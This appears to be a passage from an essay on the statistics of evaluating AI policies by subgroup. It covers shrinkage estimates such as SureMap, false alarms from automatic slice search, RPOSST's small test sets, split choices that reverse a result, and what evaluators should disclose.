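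estimate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

w = τ²/(τ² + e²)

Here e is the standard error of the subgroup's rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates around the prediction. Suppose the prediction is 60%, τ is 5 points, and a subgroup shows 30%. With 20 trials, w is 0.17 and the estimate is 55%. With 500 trials, w is 0.84 and the estimate is 35%. The ISIS-2 researchers similarly advised giving more weight to the overall result than to an outlying subgroup's own data, unless there is real evidence that the subgroups differ.

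The difficulty lies in choosing the prediction and the weights. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, developed a method for subgroups defined by several properties at once, such as age, sex and race. Applied to a game policy's maps and opponents, it would work like this:

1. Calculate the plain win rate and its approximate error for every combination of map and opponent.
2. Assume that each true rate is a sum of four parts: one shared by all combinations, one for the map, one for the opponent, and one specific to the combination.
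3. Estimate how much each part varies by minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the squared error without knowing the true rates or setting data aside.
4. Shrink each rate accordingly. If large maps are hard against every opponent, the prediction for a rarely tested opponent on a large map will be low too.

The method needs only each subgroup's average, its number of trials, and an estimate of the noise, so companies testing the same model could share these figures without sharing their raw data.

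Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing its estimates with the averages in the full data. SureMap was significantly more accurate than the other methods for hospital records and for a language model that predicted incomes, especially in small subgroups. For speech recognition, it did about as well as an older shrinkage method.

The gains were larger when SureMap also used results from other tests of the same model. An income classifier trained on Californian data was tested on data from 50 other US states and territories. Using a tenth of the data, SureMap typically halved the error of the plain subgroup averages and improved the estimates for all but two of the 50. In each of 20 sets of speech recordings, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

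But shrinkage can hide a real failure in one subgroup. In the example with 20 trials, the policy might truly win 30% of its games in that subgroup, and the estimate of 55% would make the problem look minor. The same can happen with changes between versions. Suppose the true changes across subgroups average a gain of about 4 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one subgroup with 50 games per version shows a fall of 15 points. If the win rates are near 60%, the shrunken estimate of that subgroup's change is almost zero.

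Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates lean towards "*less disparity*" and could make a model look fairer than it is, so they recommend looking at confidence intervals too. Their results don't settle whether the estimates hide failures, because the average error across subgroups can fall even when one bad subgroup is hidden. In an invented example, 19 subgroups have a true win rate of 60%, one has 30%, and each has 20 trials. Using the overall win rate for every subgroup gives an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 9 when using each subgroup's own observed rate, but it completely hides the failing subgroup.

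Shrinkage is therefore better for estimating many subgroups' win rates than for deciding whether one of them has failed. An evaluator who uses it should report the raw rate and the number of trials beside each estimate.

### Letting an algorithm find the failures

Automatic search multiplies the number of comparisons. If each trial has ten yes-or-no labels, there are 1,160 subgroups defined by one, two or three of them. If nothing had changed, testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 58 false alarms on average.

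*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) surveys tools for finding groups with high error rates, often called slices. Some search combinations of labels. Others, such as Domino, cluster the representations learned by a neural network, and some use a language model to propose descriptions. OODSelect, the earlier method for finding subsets on which the usual ranking of models fails, is broadly similar. The paper allows all these tools to be used to find candidates, provided the evaluator separates the search from the confirmation.

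That separation matters because a search keeps the groups with poor results, including those whose results are poor by chance. It can also pick out only the failures within a group. Suppose a robot handles 200 cups near the edge of a table and fails 30 times, and this 15% failure rate is normal for it. An algorithm that collects similar failures might return those 30 and leave out the 170 successes. Someone reading the output would conclude that the robot can't handle cups near the edge.

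*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) had people evaluate two search algorithms, one of them Domino, on images. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) summarises a finding by Johnson and colleagues that models that did badly on the images an algorithm returned often did not do badly on the whole group those images seemed to represent. An evaluator should therefore turn the algorithm's output into a rule anyone can apply, such as "cups within 5 cm of the edge", and run new trials on everything that fits it.

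*GH-ESD* (2025) tests whether errors become more likely as an item fits the description better. If the edge of the table causes the failures, they should become more frequent as the cup gets closer to the edge.

It is hard to know how often tools that search for weak subgroups work, because most datasets have no list of the model's true weak spots. *Domino* (2022) tests tools in many settings where the researchers already know which groups the model handles badly, and counts how often a tool finds them. A tool that succeeds there may still return false groups for a policy that has no weak spots.

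### Choosing a few test cases

Evaluators can also make fewer comparisons by testing fewer conditions. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents RPOSST, which picks a few test cases from a large pool so that a weighted average of their results is close to the average over the whole pool.

RPOSST starts from a table of results for some existing policies on every test case, then treats the choice of a smaller test as a game between two players. One player chooses the test cases and their weights. The other chooses the policy and the weighting of the full pool that make the small test's score most misleading. Repeating the game produces a test that limits the worst errors, or the worst 1% in the paper's experiments.

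In Gran Turismo 7, a racing simulator, the pool contained 46 opponents: 43 trained policies and three built-in drivers. Over 100 repetitions, each with a different fifth of the policies held back, RPOSST chose the same two opponents 90% of the time. Candidates won about half their races against one of them. The other was weaker and exposed the worst candidates. Testing against these two opponents identified the same three strongest policies as testing against all 46.

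Morrill and colleagues also used results from computer poker competitions with 12 programs in 2012 and 15 in 2017. On the 2017 data, RPOSST had noticeably smaller errors than the simpler methods for the policies hardest to score. On the 2012 data, it was among the best methods but not clearly ahead. When the racing score included a penalty for collisions, all the methods made larger errors and RPOSST lost its advantage.

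This saves a developer a lot of testing when choosing between many candidates. But RPOSST is designed to reproduce an average, so it can miss a decline that the average hides. A policy that started losing to one of the other 44 opponents could score just as well on the two-opponent test. The guarantee also applies only to policies that resemble mixtures of those in the original table, and an update that fails in a new way may not. A developer could sensibly use the short test to narrow the candidates, then run the finalist against the full pool.

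### Splits chosen to reverse a result

A dishonest evaluator can search for a split that reverses the result. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox* (Percus and Percus, 2008) shows that anyone can divide the data behind a comparison into two groups that both favour the loser. Whether the reversed results are statistically significant depends on the data.

In their example, hospital A saves 900 of 1,000 patients and hospital B saves 800 of 1,000. Dividing patients by their condition on arrival reverses the comparison:

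| Condition on arrival | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 870 of 900 (96.7%) | 590 of 600 (98.3%) |
| Poor | 30 of 100 (30.0%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) |
| All | 900 of 1,000 (90.0%) | 800 of 1,000 (80.0%) |

This may be a fair correction, since B treats more patients in poor condition. But "good" and "poor" are vague, and someone who knew the outcomes could divide the patients to favor hospital B. Percus and Percus calculate that such a split could put B ahead by as much as 4.79 standard deviations in both groups. By the usual test, a gap that large would look extremely unlikely to arise by chance, because the test doesn't account for how the evaluator chose the groups.

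The designed split would also be close to a believable one. It would put 94% of A's patients and 74% of B's in the first group, compared with 90% and 60% in the table. Percus and Percus add that the same calculation can be used honestly to look for a hidden property that matters. Its output is then a hypothesis to test on new data.

### What an evaluator has to disclose

Readers can't judge a subgroup result without knowing how many other subgroups the evaluator examined. A drop in win rate on large maps with a p-value of 0.01 is fairly strong evidence if the evaluator planned only that comparison. If it was the most striking of 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low 18% of the time. The evaluator should list every split examined, including those that showed nothing, and say which ones they chose before seeing the results. For an automatic search, they should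 list the labels used and give the number of combinations tried.

Evaluators should also report which correction they used, which tests it covers, and which trials they used for the search and which for confirmation. For every subgroup, they should give the raw number of successes and trials for both versions, even where they prefer a shrunken estimate. These counts let readers apply a different correction or combine subgroups that the evaluators separated. If the evaluators left out any test cases, they should say what they omitted.

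Evaluators can estimate how large a gap chance produces by splitting the same results by something that can't matter, such as whether a trial's number is odd or even. One such split gives only a rough estimate, but a computer can assign trials thousands of times to random groups of the same sizes as the real subgroups and record the worst group's result each time. If the worst real subgroup did no worse than most of these recorded results, the evaluator has little reason to think it differs from the rest.
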